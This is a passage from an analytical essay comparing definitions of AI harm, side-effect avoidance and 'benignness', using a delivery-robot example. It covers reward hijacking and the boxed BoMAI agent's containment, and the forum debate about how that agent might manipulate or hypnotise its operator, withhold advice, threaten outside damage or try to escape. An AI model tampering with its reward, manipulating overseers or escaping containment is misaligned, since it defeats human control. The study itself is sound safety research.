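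Armstrong and Levinstein think this procedure could be dangerous with a powerful AI. A designer might lower the weight a million times while the AI did nothing, and the next reduction might skip the useful range and cause a disaster. Lindner and colleagues agree that steps of a fixed size can jump over the safe range. In the delivery robot's room, the range is wide, from about 0.52 to 11.4 with discounting, but we can calculate it only because we know the rewards and all four states. Lindner and colleagues also suggest that the agent could stop and ask a person what to do when the penalty is high.

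*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the hand-chosen weight λ with one that changes as the agent runs. It also extends attainable utility preservation from Q-values to arbitrary scoring functions. It adjusts λ with conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that use past errors to keep a future error rate within a chosen limit. This gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes that holds after a finite number of observations.

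This removes much of the guesswork about λ, though somebody must still decide which outcomes are undesirable. Limiting a long-run rate suits damage that people can record and recover from, such as a broken vase. It protects much less against the single sweeping change that worried Armstrong and Levinstein, because there might be no later run in which to use a corrected weight.

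## Where harm avoidance and side-effect avoidance disagree

A side-effect penalty applies whether or not anyone minds the change, while an action counts as harmful only if it leaves somebody worse off. The two approaches can therefore give different results for the same behaviour. The delivery robot's room is small enough to work out both results.

### Four cases in the robot's room

In the table, harm means Richens and colleagues' counterfactual harm, and deviation means Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability, without discounting. Both measures compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, unless the table gives another baseline.

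| Case | What happens | Harm | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's vase | The robot takes the short way. The vase's owner ordered the parcel, and values the vase at 5 and the delivery at 6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neighbour's vase | The robot takes the short way. A neighbour owns the vase, values it at 5 and gains nothing from the delivery | 5 | 0.5 |
| Injury | The robot takes the long way and hurts a bystander, who recovers fully. The cost to her is 1 | 1 | 0 |
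| Falling vase | The vase falls by itself while the robot stands still. The owner values it at 5 | 0, or 5 if catching it is the default action | 0, or 0.5 against the starting state |

If the robot had done nothing, the owner would have kept a vase worth 5 to her. If it takes the short way, she loses the vase but receives a parcel worth 6, so she is better off by 1 and the harm is zero. The formula for harm stops a gain in one possible outcome from cancelling a loss in another, but within a single outcome it compares totals, so the value of the parcel offsets the loss of the vase.

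That seems right if the long way is blocked, since the owner would presumably accept the exchange, but wrong if it is open, because she could have had both the vase and the parcel, worth 11 together. If the long way is the default action, breaking the vase does a harm of 5. A robot that maximises her harm-penalised utility would take the long way anyway, as 11 is more than 6. But a robot that only has to be quick and do no harm compared with doing nothing may break the vase.

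One way to stop gains from cancelling losses is to consider each good separately. Richens and colleagues describe the philosopher Matthew Hanser's account, on which a person suffers a harm with respect to some basic good if she loses a quantity of that good. If a vase counts as such a good, its owner suffers a harm when it breaks, even though she comes out ahead overall. Richens and colleagues object that this account does not connect the loss to anyone's action. Under it, the harm would be the same if a cat had broken the vase.

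In the neighbour's case, the harm depends on whose utility goes into the formula. Richens and colleagues use the utility of a single user. If the user is the person who ordered the parcel, the robot does her no harm and benefits her by 6. If the designer uses everyone's total utility instead, it rises from 5 to 6 and the harm is still zero. The designer finds the neighbour's loss of 5 only by calculating harm separately for each person. The deviation is 0.5 whoever owns the vase, because the four states do not include ownership. It would also be 0.5 if the vase were rubbish.

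The bystander's injury does not affect the deviation because the states record only the robot's position and the vase's condition. Adding her pain to the states might not help, because reachability measures what remains possible afterwards, and a painful episode may not rule anything out. Suppose each of the four states has two versions, one with the bystander in pain and one without. Once she recovers, the robot can reach all eight states again, so the deviation is still zero. The designer could instead record permanently whether the robot has ever hurt her. The injury would then make four of the eight states unreachable, giving a deviation of 0.5. The broken vase gives the same deviation, although the injury costs 1 and the vase 5.

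When the vase falls by itself and the robot does nothing, both measures are zero if the baseline is inaction. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) defend this result for side effects in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, arguing that doing nothing can have bad outcomes but the agent does not cause them. Whether the result is also right for harm depends on the robot's duties, much as it depended on Batman's when he kept the golf clubs. If the owner bought the robot to guard her vases, the natural default is to catch the vase, so the harm is 5.

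Comparing with the starting state gives a deviation of 0.5 regardless of any duty the robot has. The deviation would be the same if the owner had smashed the vase on purpose. A designer who thinks the robot should catch falling vases can also use catching them as the baseline for deviation. So disagreements about omissions are mostly disagreements about the baseline, and they arise for both kinds of definition.

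### When the task itself is harmful

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot sent to buy coffee kills everyone in the coffee shop standing between it and the coffee. This is a failure under both definitions, because the deaths harm the victims and were not needed for the task.

Suppose a customer orders the delivery robot to smash the neighbour's vase. The task requires breaking the vase, so the breakage is not a side effect in the ordinary sense. The penalty formula gives a similar result, because it treats the vase like anything else the task requires the robot to break. If the order earns a reward of 10 and smashing the vase has a deviation of 0.5, the robot receives 10 − 0.5β and carries out the order whenever β is below 20.

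A common way of setting β makes this worse. In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest β that still lets the agent complete its task, which assumes that the task is acceptable. When the robot is ordered to smash the vase, this method sets β just below 20, so the robot will always obey.

The harm to the neighbour is 5 whatever the customer intended. If the robot values the customer's satisfaction at 10 and subtracts λ times the neighbour's harm, it refuses the order when λ is above 2. Below that, it smashes the vase, but the harm formula still includes the neighbour's loss. The deviation can be zero even for a much worse order, such as delivering a parcel of poison. If the robot takes the long way, all four states remain reachable, because none of them records whether the recipient is alive.

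A defender of side-effect penalties can reply that they are meant to cover what the designer forgot to mention, not to judge tasks. On this view, somebody else should decide which orders the agent accepts, for example by defining unauthorised actions. This division of work is fair, but it means that the safety of an agent with few side effects depends on the orders it receives.

Some definitions of side effects nearly remove the distinction from harm. *Negative side effects*, a reference entry on AI safety by Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, uses the term for all unintended harm that a system causes as a secondary effect of its operation. On this definition, the neighbour's vase and the bystander's injury are negative side effects, but the owner's vase is not one if the delivery makes up for the loss. The ordered smashing is harmful but not a side effect, because somebody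 intended it.

They also object to methods that write side effects into the agent's objective. They argue that once the designer penalises an effect, it becomes part of the specification and is no longer a side effect in the original sense. In their view, the harder problem is damage that nobody knew about during training. This describes the problem well, but nobody can test it directly as a definition, because it depends on what the designers had in mind as well as on what the agent did.

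### Whether side effects can be defined without values

To calculate the harm to the neighbour, the robot needs to know that she exists, that she owns the vase, how much it matters to her and what she would have had otherwise. Side-effect measures are attractive mainly because the robot can calculate the deviation from only the states of the room and the ways of getting from one to another. Amodei and colleagues add that the same side effects are often bad for many tasks. Knocking over furniture is probably a mistake whether the robot is delivering parcels or cleaning floors, so one solution might work for both.

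Lindner and colleagues split the reward into one part for the task and another for how the agent should behave in its surroundings whatever its task is. Designers find the second part much harder to write because it has to cover everything that could go wrong. A penalty on change roughly approximates this second part.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, a practical guide from 2021, argues the opposite, that an agent must understand the value of everything in its environment, relative to the importance of its objective, to avoid negative side effects. Even Amodei and colleagues, in a passage quoted by Alamdari and colleagues, treat avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding costs to other people: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." In Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant example, an agent with only this proxy releases a little poison rather than a lot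 of oxygen. They conclude that current measures still need some notion of value, and that nobody knows how best to supply it.

Choosing which states to list also involves judgements of value. Suppose the designer describes the broken vase as nine different arrangements of the pieces, and the robot can sweep the pieces from any arrangement into any other. The vase now has ten possible conditions and the robot two positions, which makes 20 states. Breaking the vase rules out only the two states in which it is intact, so the deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

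If the designer instead records nine directions in which an intact vase can face, and only one broken condition, breaking it rules out 18 of the 20 states and the deviation is 0.9. With the rewards from the earlier example, 1 for the short way and 0.8 for the long way, the robot spares the vase when β is above 2 under the first description and above about 0.22 under the second, although the vase and the damage are the same in both. Giving every state equal weight therefore gives the most weight to whatever the designer described in the most detail.

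Choosing unequal weights, or auxiliary goals, is more openly a judgement about what matters. So is choosing the baseline, as the falling vase shows.

Some methods try to get this information from people without asking them to write it all down. Krakovna and colleagues describe one in which the agent asks a supervisor which features of the environment it may change, and another in which it infers people's preferences from how they have arranged their surroundings. Both need a list of features to start from. A third method, inverse reward design, treats the designer's reward as incomplete and makes the agent cautious in situations the designer did not consider. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* cites this method as evidence that practical progress is possible, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that it also makes the agent avoid new situations that would have been beneficial.

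Side effects therefore cannot be defined without any values. Deciding that the vase's condition is worth recording is a judgement about what matters, but a much simpler one than estimating what the vase is worth to each person who might own it. The simpler judgement also protects owners the designer has never heard of. It is less accurate, though, because the robot receives the same penalty for breaking an heirloom as for breaking a piece of rubbish, and no penalty for the bystander's pain.

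### Preserving future tasks

Two later definitions combine features of both approaches. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues start from the idea that side effects matter partly because we may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A robot that breaks a vase today cannot put flowers in it tomorrow. Defining side effects then becomes the simpler problem of defining possible future tasks.

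Each future task consists of reaching one particular state. Write F(i) for the probability that the ith task comes next, and N for the number of steps that the agent, starting from state s and doing its best, would need to complete it. The agent receives an extra reward of

*βD(s) × Σ F(i) × E[γᴺ]*

where β is the importance of future tasks relative to the present one, and γ is a discount below 1. D(s) is 1 if the present task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise, because Krakovna and colleagues interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the task ends at any given step. They make all future tasks equally likely.

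This simple version, like the starting-state baseline in the Sushi world, gives the agent a reason to interfere. For example, the agent might take away a person's food so that future tasks involving the food stay possible. Krakovna and colleagues give an exact test for this incentive, which starts by setting the reward for the present task to zero. The agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy would then earn more of the extra reward than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing.

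To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second agent that starts from wherever the baseline policy would have led. The real agent earns the reward for a future task only when both agents have completed it. If the real agent needs n steps and the imaginary one needs n′, the reward is γ raised to the larger of the two numbers. The real agent therefore loses reward if it makes a task harder than it would have been by default, and gains nothing by making one easier. They prove that when actions have predictable effects, no policy earns more of this reward than the baseline policy, and the agent has the same incentives as under relative reachability.

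The comparison is harder when events are random. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should not interfere when the person would have knocked the vase over, and should avoid breaking it otherwise, so it has to know which case it is in. A simulation can replay the same random events with a different policy, but the researchers do not know how to do this outside a simulation.

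In one test, the agent collected coins in a small maze and could reach them sooner by pushing boxes into places where they would be permanently stuck. In the version with three boxes, agents with no extra reward got all three stuck. So did agents rewarded for being able to return to the starting state, which is impossible once any coin has been collected. The exact version of the future-task reward needed more memory than the computer had, but an approximation calculated by a neural network reduced the average to about one stuck box.

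The definition makes it easier to discuss which values to include. In the delivery robot's room, the short route makes two of the four future tasks impossible, a loss of 0.5 if we ignore discounting. Hardly anyone will ask a robot to make sure a vase is broken, and if the designer gives the tasks that require this a probability of zero, the loss rises to 1. People may find it easier to say which tasks they expect to need than to assign a weight to every state. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the probabilities from human feedback.

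*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applies a similar idea to robots that do one task after another. In its example, a robot has to clear a block out of the way. A planner that considers only the current task puts it in the blue region, where the next task requires a different block, so the robot has to move it again. A planner that also estimates the effort of later tasks puts the block in the white region first, which takes slightly more effort. The misplaced block harms nobody and is easy to move, and it counts as a side effect only because it adds to the robot's later work.

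The future-task definition has the same limitation, because it covers only what the agent itself could do next. If the robot leaves the front-door key on a shelf that it can reach and the owner cannot, the robot can still do every future task it could do before, but the owner cannot get out of the house.

### Considering what happens to others

Alamdari and colleagues want the agent to consider other people's future wellbeing and what they will be able to do. They represent this with value functions. A value function V gives the reward somebody could expect to collect from each state onwards. The agent needs a set of possible value functions and a probability P(V) for each, but it does not need to know exactly who else is around or what they want.

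During the run, the agent receives its own reward r multiplied by α₁. If its last action takes it to the final state s′, it receives

*α₁r + γα₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)*

Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients. The agent ignores everyone else if α₂ = 0 and ignores its own reward if α₁ = 0. They give two alternatives to the sum. One replaces it with the lowest V(s′) among the value functions with positive probability, to guard against rare disasters. The other replaces each V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so that the agent loses reward for leaving people worse off but gains none for leaving them better off.

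For example, the three rules give different results when several agents will want to play with a doll and the first one decides where to leave it. Under the sum rule, the first agent puts the doll close to most of the others. Under the worst-case rule, it minimises the doll's distance from the furthest agent. Under the rule that counts only losses, it leaves the doll where it is, because moving the doll would make things worse for one of the others.

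The table applies two definitions to the robot's room. The first is the future-task definition, with doing nothing as the baseline. The second is the losses-only version of the considerate definition, with only the affected person's value function and no discounting.

| Case | Share of future tasks lost | Loss of the person's future wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's vase | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neighbour's vase | 0.5 | 5 |
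| Injury | 0 | 0 |
| Falling vase | 0 | 5 |

The considerate definition gives the same result as the harm formula for the two broken vases, and it has the same weakness as that formula when one person both gains and loses. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may cause negative side effects and do just enough good to make up for them. Under the plain sum, the robot would have a reason to take the long way, which leaves the owner with 11 instead of 6.

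It misses the injury because it measures only how people fare after the robot has finished, and by then the bystander has recovered. In this version, Alamdari and colleagues assume that others act only once the agent is done, as when a household robot works while the family is out. Their other version, in which the agent and others act at the same time, adds a share of everyone's reward at every step, so it would count the injury.

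The baseline is the starting state, so the falling vase counts as a loss and the robot has a reason to catch it. But if the owner were throwing away a vase she no longer wanted, her value function would give it little or no value, and the robot would have no reason to stop her. A measure that counts reachable states cannot distinguish these two cases.

Considerate agents may interfere with one person to protect another. In an example with a garden, an agent, Alice and Bob all want to reach an exit by the shortest path, and each step reduces the walker's reward by 1. The path crosses Alice's flowers, and her reward falls by 20 whenever someone walks on them. The agent weights its own reward and Bob's by a coefficient of 1. If Alice's coefficient is 0, the agent tramples the flowers, and if it is 1, the agent walks round them. If it is 10, the agent builds a fence, which reduces its own reward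 by 50 and forces Bob to take the longer path too. The fence is a large change that no task required, and it leaves Bob slightly worse off. Somebody has to choose the coefficients, and whether the agent should build the fence depends on whether Alice's flowers deserve ten times as much weight as Bob's time.

An agent that gives even a little weight to another agent's score can still prevent a lot of damage. In another test, two agents had to make a box in a factory with only one key. An agent that ignored the other left with the key and scored −24, while the other couldn't finish and scored −123. Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by 1 and raised the second's by 90, so the first agent returned it whenever its weight on the other's score was above 1/90. When the weight was above 1, it let the other go first.

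Alamdari and colleagues do not explain how to obtain realistic value functions, though they mention observation, simulation and crowdsourcing. They also note the old philosophical problem that different people's utilities may be on different scales. Their definition can give an agent a reason never to finish, if finishing would bring a large penalty for what it has done to others. They prove that this cannot happen if every step gives the agent a negative reward, rewards are not discounted and the agent can finish from any state.

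In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) describe an earlier method that does not need other people's value functions. The agent estimates how another agent will fare by working out what reward it would itself get in the other's position. The researchers think this could complement penalties for changing the environment. The method works only if the two agents want some of the same things. A delivery robot that places no value on the vase would see no loss in breaking it, even if it imagined itself in the neighbour's place.

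Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) return to the idea in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, using the example of a robot chef in a shared student kitchen. The robot should clean up, leave some milk for others and keep allergens out of their ingredients. One version of the definition replaces people's value functions with a list of activities they might want to do, such as making breakfast, and the states from which they could start each one. If all the activities are equally likely, the robot's extra reward is proportional to the number that are still possible when it finishes.

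This version is close to a side-effect measure because it counts possibilities regardless of how much anyone enjoys them. But the possibilities it counts are those of the people who use the kitchen. It would register the key left on the high shelf if "leave the house" was on the list. It would miss the bystander's injury, because she can still do everything she could do before.

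## Defining benignness by what the agent has reason to bring about

Definitions of harm and of side effects judge an agent by the results of its actions. A third family of definitions judges an agent by what it is trying to achieve, or by what it would gain from achieving it. Suppose a camera fault hides the neighbour's vase from the delivery robot, and the robot drives into the vase and breaks it. The neighbour has lost a vase and two of the room's four states can no longer be reached, but the robot had no reason to bring about either result.

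### Christiano's two definitions

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was using the word "benign" in a technical sense by 2017. He called an AI malign if it optimises for something bad, and benign otherwise. A benign policy had to stay benign on every possible input, however unusual. But he accepted that a benign AI might still destroy the world through incompetence. He also counted an AI as benign if it let harmful messages from other AIs reach its user, much as a window is benign even though it doesn't protect people from what they see through it.

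Christiano wanted to use benignness in a plan to build capable AI in stages. A person trains a weak assistant, works with many copies of it to train a stronger one, and repeats the process. If every stage preserves benignness, the final AI is benign too. But he warned that a small chance of failure might grow rapidly over many stages.

In April 2018 he similarly defined an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. An assistant who buys apples for a woman who prefers oranges is aligned if he bought them because he thought she liked apples. He can also fail to notice a bad side effect and still be aligned. Teaching him more about her tastes makes him a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

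These definitions are hard to apply because nobody has settled what it means for a program to try to do something. Christiano called his own definition of alignment extremely imprecise. He also warned against assuming that an AI is trying to achieve the objective its designers trained it on. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but people don't generally try to have as many children as possible.

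Cohen and colleagues ask whether the agent could, according to its world-model, earn more reward by changing something outside its task. This replaces the broader question about what the agent is trying to do. They answer it with a theorem that applies only to an agent in an unusual set-up.

### An agent in a sealed room

They call their agent BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, and designed it to avoid a failure they expect from any sufficiently capable agent that maximises reward. If such an agent could take over the process that supplies its reward and stop people from interfering, it could give itself the maximum reward for the rest of its life. They call this reward hijacking, and they regard it as the correct behaviour for a reward maximiser, so more careful training would not remove it.

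BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. Its only actions are texts of limited length, shown on a screen. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps. The room has one door, and pressing the button to open it ends the episode before the door moves. The agent gets a reward of 0 for any remaining steps. The next episode starts only when an operator begins it, and the door then locks again. The computer has no connection to the outside, and Cohen and colleagues propose a room design that blocks every known way for information to leave.

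The operator is not a safety measure. An automatic scorer could reward simple tasks, but judging a research plan takes a person.

A second person, the mentor, helps the agent learn. At the start of an episode, the agent may hand all its choices to the mentor, and it does this more often when it expects to learn more. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a forum post about an earlier draft, Cohen (2019) explained why the agent does not explore by itself. He wrote that the automatic methods he had considered would explore without limit, so an agent using one would have to try killing everyone to check that this didn't earn a reward.

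Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent relies on the mentor less and less, and that in the long run its expected reward is at least as high as the mentor's. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the possibilities the agent considers. One way to ensure this is to include every computable function, but then no real computer could run BoMAI.

### Why influence outside the room earns nothing

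In each episode, the agent chooses its actions to maximise the reward for that episode alone. Its text can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, and by then the operator has given every reward for the episode. Suppose the agent could talk the operator into building a machine that seized control of the laboratory. The machine might raise the rewards in later episodes, but the agent gives those no weight. An agent that maximised its total reward over all episodes would have a reason to ask for the machine.

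This argument is about the real room, but the agent plans with a world-model that it has to learn. Cohen and colleagues point out one mistake in that model that experience might never correct. The reward the operator types is stored as a number in the computer's memory. In one possible world-model, the operator model, the reward is what the operator types. In another, the memory model, the reward is whatever number the memory cell eventually holds. An agent planning with the memory model would have a reason to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, he started a process that changed the number.

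As long as nobody tampers with the memory, the two models predict the same observations and rewards. The agent could therefore predict every episode perfectly and still plan with the memory model. Cohen and colleagues conclude that good causal structure in the set-up does not by itself ensure that the agent behaves well.

### A penalty on memory

Their solution is to give the memory model a handicap. Each world-model is a program that predicts observations and rewards from the agent's actions. While it predicts the events of an episode, the program may use only L cells of working memory. Between episodes it may use as much as it likes. The agent gives each program a starting weight proportional to

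*βᴸ*

where β is a number between 0 and 1. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and plans each episode with the single most probable model.

Suppose two programs are alike except that the second needs 10 more cells. The second starts with about a thousandth of the first one's weight if β is 0.5, and a ten-billionth if β is 0.1.

The operator model can treat the outside world as unchanging during an episode and compute the changes afterwards, when its memory is not limited. To predict the rewards of an episode, the memory model must first compute, within the limited memory, what the operator will do after he leaves and how that will affect the computer.

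### The definition and the theorem

A program's output is only a number, so Cohen and colleagues need a way to connect it with the world. They define a real-world feature as any function of the state of the world that takes values between 0 and 1, such as the last reward the operator typed. A world-model models a feature if, for every possible sequence of actions, the rewards it predicts have the same probabilities as the feature would have in reality. Maximising reward in the model then amounts to maximising that feature in the world. Their Definition 5 can be put as follows:

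*A world-model is benign if it models a feature that does not depend, in any episode, on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode.*

The operator model is benign because the typed reward depends only on what happens in the room. The memory model is not, because the final contents of the cell depend on what the operator does outside. Cohen and colleagues admit that making "feature" mathematically precise would be an enormous project, and they assume only that it is possible in principle.

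The theorem also needs the Space Requirements Assumption, which compares the memory needs of other world-models with those of a perfectly accurate one, μ. A model is ε-accurate from some episode onwards if, given the agent's policy, the probability it assigns to any set of future events is within ε of the true one. The assumption is that, for small enough ε, every ε-accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than μ, with probability 1.

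The reasoning is that any accurate model has to represent the room, and one that isn't benign also has to represent some of the outside world. For evidence, Cohen and colleagues looked at agents on the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks. Among agents that performed above the median, those for larger environments used more memory. This supports the general idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it is weak evidence for the assumption, which compares two models of the same room.

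An objection to the earlier draft, which penalised computing time instead of memory, also seems relevant. Cohen awarded David Krueger a prize for suggesting that a model might reuse its simulation of human thoughts to simulate future events. An operator in the room who is thinking about his evening plans has a rough picture of the outside world in mind, so an accurate model of him may already contain some of what the memory model needs.

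Given the assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove their Theorem 5:

*As β approaches 0, the probability that the agent's chosen world-model is benign in every episode after some point approaches 1.*

The proof combines three facts:

1. With probability 1, the chosen model is ε-accurate from some episode onwards.
2. By assumption, an ε-accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than μ.
3. As β approaches 0, the probability that the chosen model eventually stops using more memory than μ approaches 1.

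Suppose all three facts hold, but the agent keeps returning to models that are not benign. Take an episode in which it uses such a model, late enough for the first and third facts to apply. The model is accurate and not benign, so it needs more memory than μ, which contradicts the third fact.

To prove the third fact, Cohen and colleagues combine all the models that need more memory than μ into one. If μ starts with more than c times the weight of this combined model, the probability that the combined model keeps overtaking μ for ever is less than 1/c. For example, a designer who wants that probability below 1 per cent needs a β small enough that μ starts with more than 100 times the combined model's weight.

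The designer doesn't know μ, so she can't calculate how small β has to be. And a very small β lowers the starting weight of μ relative to cruder models that need less memory, so the agent will presumably need more evidence before it predicts well.

### No date for the guarantee

The theorem does not limit how many episodes can pass before the agent's model becomes permanently benign. An agent that tried to escape its room in each of the first thousand episodes and never again would be consistent with the theorem. In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Christiano remarked that this kind of safety implicitly assumes that nothing irreversible goes wrong in the meantime.

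He also thought a guarantee about the limit was easier to obtain than the draft suggested. Whenever the agent acts on a false belief that tampering will bring reward, the model behind that belief predicts wrongly and loses weight. The agent can therefore make only finitely many such attempts, even without a special handicap for the memory model. Cohen answered that he had wanted a proof that did not depend on the agent trying dangerous things first. That is an advantage of his approach, although the theorem as worded does not include it.

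Wei Dai won the largest prize, $120, for one version of a stranger problem raised in the same discussion. The most probable world-model might be a program that simulates intelligent beings with their own goals. These beings could predict the agent's observations accurately until the agent relied on them, then give false predictions that served their goals. Cohen estimated a chance of about one in five that such a model would dominate the draft's agent at some stage, and conceded that this was very high. The published version uses a different penalty, but its theorem still concerns only the limit.

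Cohen and colleagues argue informally that, in the early episodes, the agent will soon learn that opening the door ends its reward, particularly if the mentor demonstrates it. It should learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. They admit that some readers will find this argument unconvincing. Such learning does make early plots less likely, but the memory model predicts the same zero rewards after the door opens, so the demonstrations are not evidence against that model and only the penalty on memory counts against it. Cohen and Hutter later designed a pessimistic agent to obtain a guarantee that covers its whole lifetime.

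### Whether "benign" was the right word

Cohen's draft had called the agent itself benign. Dai objected that this meaning matched neither ordinary usage nor an earlier technical definition, presumably Christiano's. An agent that was "benign" in this sense would manipulate its operator's mind to get the maximum reward if it could. Cohen had offered cash prizes for comments on the forum post, and Dai won 20 dollars for this objection and 40 for describing a plausible dangerous side effect.

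Dai thought that if episodes and answers were long enough, there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the best way to earn reward would be hypnosis or something like it. He worried most about ordinary persuasion. The agent might persuade the operator of a world view that implied he should be generous to the agent, or give him a series of answers that felt deeply insightful. The operator might then want to share these ideas. Dai feared that bad but very persuasive ideas could spread widely enough to permanently limit what humanity achieves, even if the agent never aimed for this.

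Cohen agreed that nothing guaranteed what would happen to the operator. He used "benign" to mean that the agent had no goals in the outside world that would help it earn reward, and his intuition for the word was "not existentially dangerous". He argued that something as surprising as human extinction is likely if a superintelligent system aims at it but unlikely if nothing does. An operator devoted to the agent would still lack the skills to take over the world, and the agent would gain nothing by teaching him.

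This reply is good for extinction, since very few of the things an operator might do after leaving the room would cause it. It is less convincing for persuasion. The agent selects ideas for their power over one person, and ideas with great power over one person often appeal to others too. The agent would therefore be selecting for something close to what makes an idea spread, even though it gained nothing from the spread.

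The two also disagreed about whether engineers could fix the problem by trial and error, and they left the question unresolved. Cohen proposed dividing the room so that a second person could watch the operator for signs of hypnosis and end the episode. Cohen argued that if this failed, the result would not be catastrophic, and the engineers could change the set-up again. Dai replied that blocking one form of manipulation after another, and restarting the agent each time, makes the agent more likely to find a catastrophic form.

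Another commenter argued that BoMAI would never solve a problem harder than manipulating its operator, because manipulation would earn the same reward with less effort. He thought this also kept the agent safe, because if the designers made the operator very hard to manipulate, the agent would have more reason to look for a flaw in the room. Cohen thought the safety came instead from the agent's lack of goals outside the room, and said the agent would lack such goals if and only if the room was secure.

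Dai suggested "unambitious" as a better word. Cohen asked about "aligned", in the sense that the agent's goals would not interfere with ours because they were limited to events in the room. Under Christiano's definition, though, BoMAI isn't aligned, since it tries to earn reward whether or not the operator wants it to. Christiano had treated locking an AI in a secure box as an alternative to aligning it.

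Cohen adopted Dai's word. In May 2019 he explained that he still suspected the agent was benign for its whole lifetime, but that the new title used "asymptotically" and "unambitious" because that was all he had formally shown. The published paper still uses "benign" in Definition 5, but there it describes a world-model. An agent that plans with a benign world-model counts as unambitious.

An extended version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), keeps the new term "unambitiousness" and takes it to mean that affecting the outside world in any particular way is not useful for earning reward in the current episode. It restates the result as a claim that the agent eventually learns a world-model that includes the fact that intervening outside has no effect on its reward. Cohen and colleagues add that the model need not contain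 anything people would recognise as a representation of the world, so they treat it as a black box. An engineer inspecting the model might therefore learn little about whether it had become benign yet.

### Harms and side effects that remain possible

The theorem guarantees only that, eventually and with high probability, the agent will not base its choice of text on what the text will cause outside the room. It may still choose text for other reasons that causes the same damage. All the outcomes in the table are possible even when the agent's world-model is benign.

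| What the agent does | What it gains | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a convincing but wrong answer | Reward from a satisfied operator | The operator acts on the answer |
| Tells an ill operator that he doesn't need a doctor | Reward for the rest of the episode | He gets worse |
| Persuades the operator of a false world view | A more generous operator | He spreads it |
| Recommends wind farms | Reward for good advice | Birds die and pests multiply |
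| Threatens damage outside unless it gets full reward | Reward, if the threat works | The operator does what it demands, or the damage happens |
| Simulates people who suffer | More accurate predictions | Suffering inside the computer |

Dai gave the example of the ill operator in the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. If the agent tells the operator to see a doctor, he leaves and the agent earns nothing for the remaining steps, so it has an incentive not to tell him. This incentive comes from the same door rule that makes the agent unambitious. Dai suggested letting the operator enter one total reward whenever he likes, and Cohen agreed that this was possible. The agent would then have no reason to keep him in the room, though it would still have an incentive to please him.

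Another commenter gave the wind farms as an example of advice that looks good but has unforeseen consequences. The agent cannot correct the advice, because the episode has ended by the time the birds start dying. A side-effect measure with enough detail about the countryside would count the bird deaths as a large deviation, but Definition 5 allows outside effects of any size, as long as the reward doesn't depend on them.

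Cohen and colleagues consider the threat a more serious concern than deception. The agent doesn't care what happens outside, so it has no incentive to disable a threat it has made. They give two reasons to think the danger is not extreme. First, the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, so he could prevent the damage by doing nothing once he left. Second, an existential catastrophe is probably not the most credible threat the agent could make. The first reason holds only if the operator knows which of his actions to avoid, but Cohen and colleagues say he might serve the agent unknowingly.

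Benignness also does not protect the vase. Suppose the robot's room is the sealed room, and the robot earns its reward for a quick delivery before the door opens. Its world-model can be benign even if the robot always takes the short way and breaks the vase, because the vase is inside the room, where the definition lets the agent pursue reward by any means.

People could also undo the arrangement. One commenter on the forum post expected the system's owners to remove the safety measures so they could use the agent continuously in the outside world. Cohen thought the owners would keep the measures if they believed humanity would be wiped out without them. The commenter replied that rival groups, such as Chinese and American operators, would still have a strong incentive to take risks for power.

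The last row of the table comes from a commenter called cousin_it, who asked how the agent would avoid running simulations with a lot of suffering in them. Cohen answered that it wouldn't, and that somebody would have to add this feature.

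## Whether compliance can be checked

Suppose an inspector has a recording of one of the delivery robot's runs and must decide whether the robot behaved safely. If the definition only forbids breaking the vase, the recording is enough. If the robot broke the vase, the inspector can point to the moment it happened, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation.

Computer scientists call a rule of this kind a safety property, a term that Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made precise in the 1980s. Even "the printer never uses red ink" is a safety property, though it has nothing to do with danger. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb rule is another example, as is the standard Jilk uses, under which an agent fails as soon as it turns a good history into a bad one. He accepts that an agent that then makes amends is better than one that doesn't, but it has still failed.

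Some rules about a single run take longer to check. If the robot has to leave the furniture as it found it, the inspector must wait until the run ends. If the robot has to put the furniture back but has no deadline, no recording can show a violation, because the robot might still do it.

A single run also cannot show that an agent exceeds a limit on probability. RobotCorp would need about 30,000 independent three-month trials without one unacceptable harm to be 95 per cent confident, from testing alone, that its coding agent stays below its limit of 1 in 10,000.

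### Comparing with a run that never happened

If the definition forbids harm, a recording of a robot breaking a neighbour's vase isn't enough to show a violation, because the neighbour is worse off only if the vase would otherwise have survived. The inspector also needs a second run in which the robot takes the default action and everything it cannot affect stays the same. In that run, a cat might have knocked the vase over anyway.

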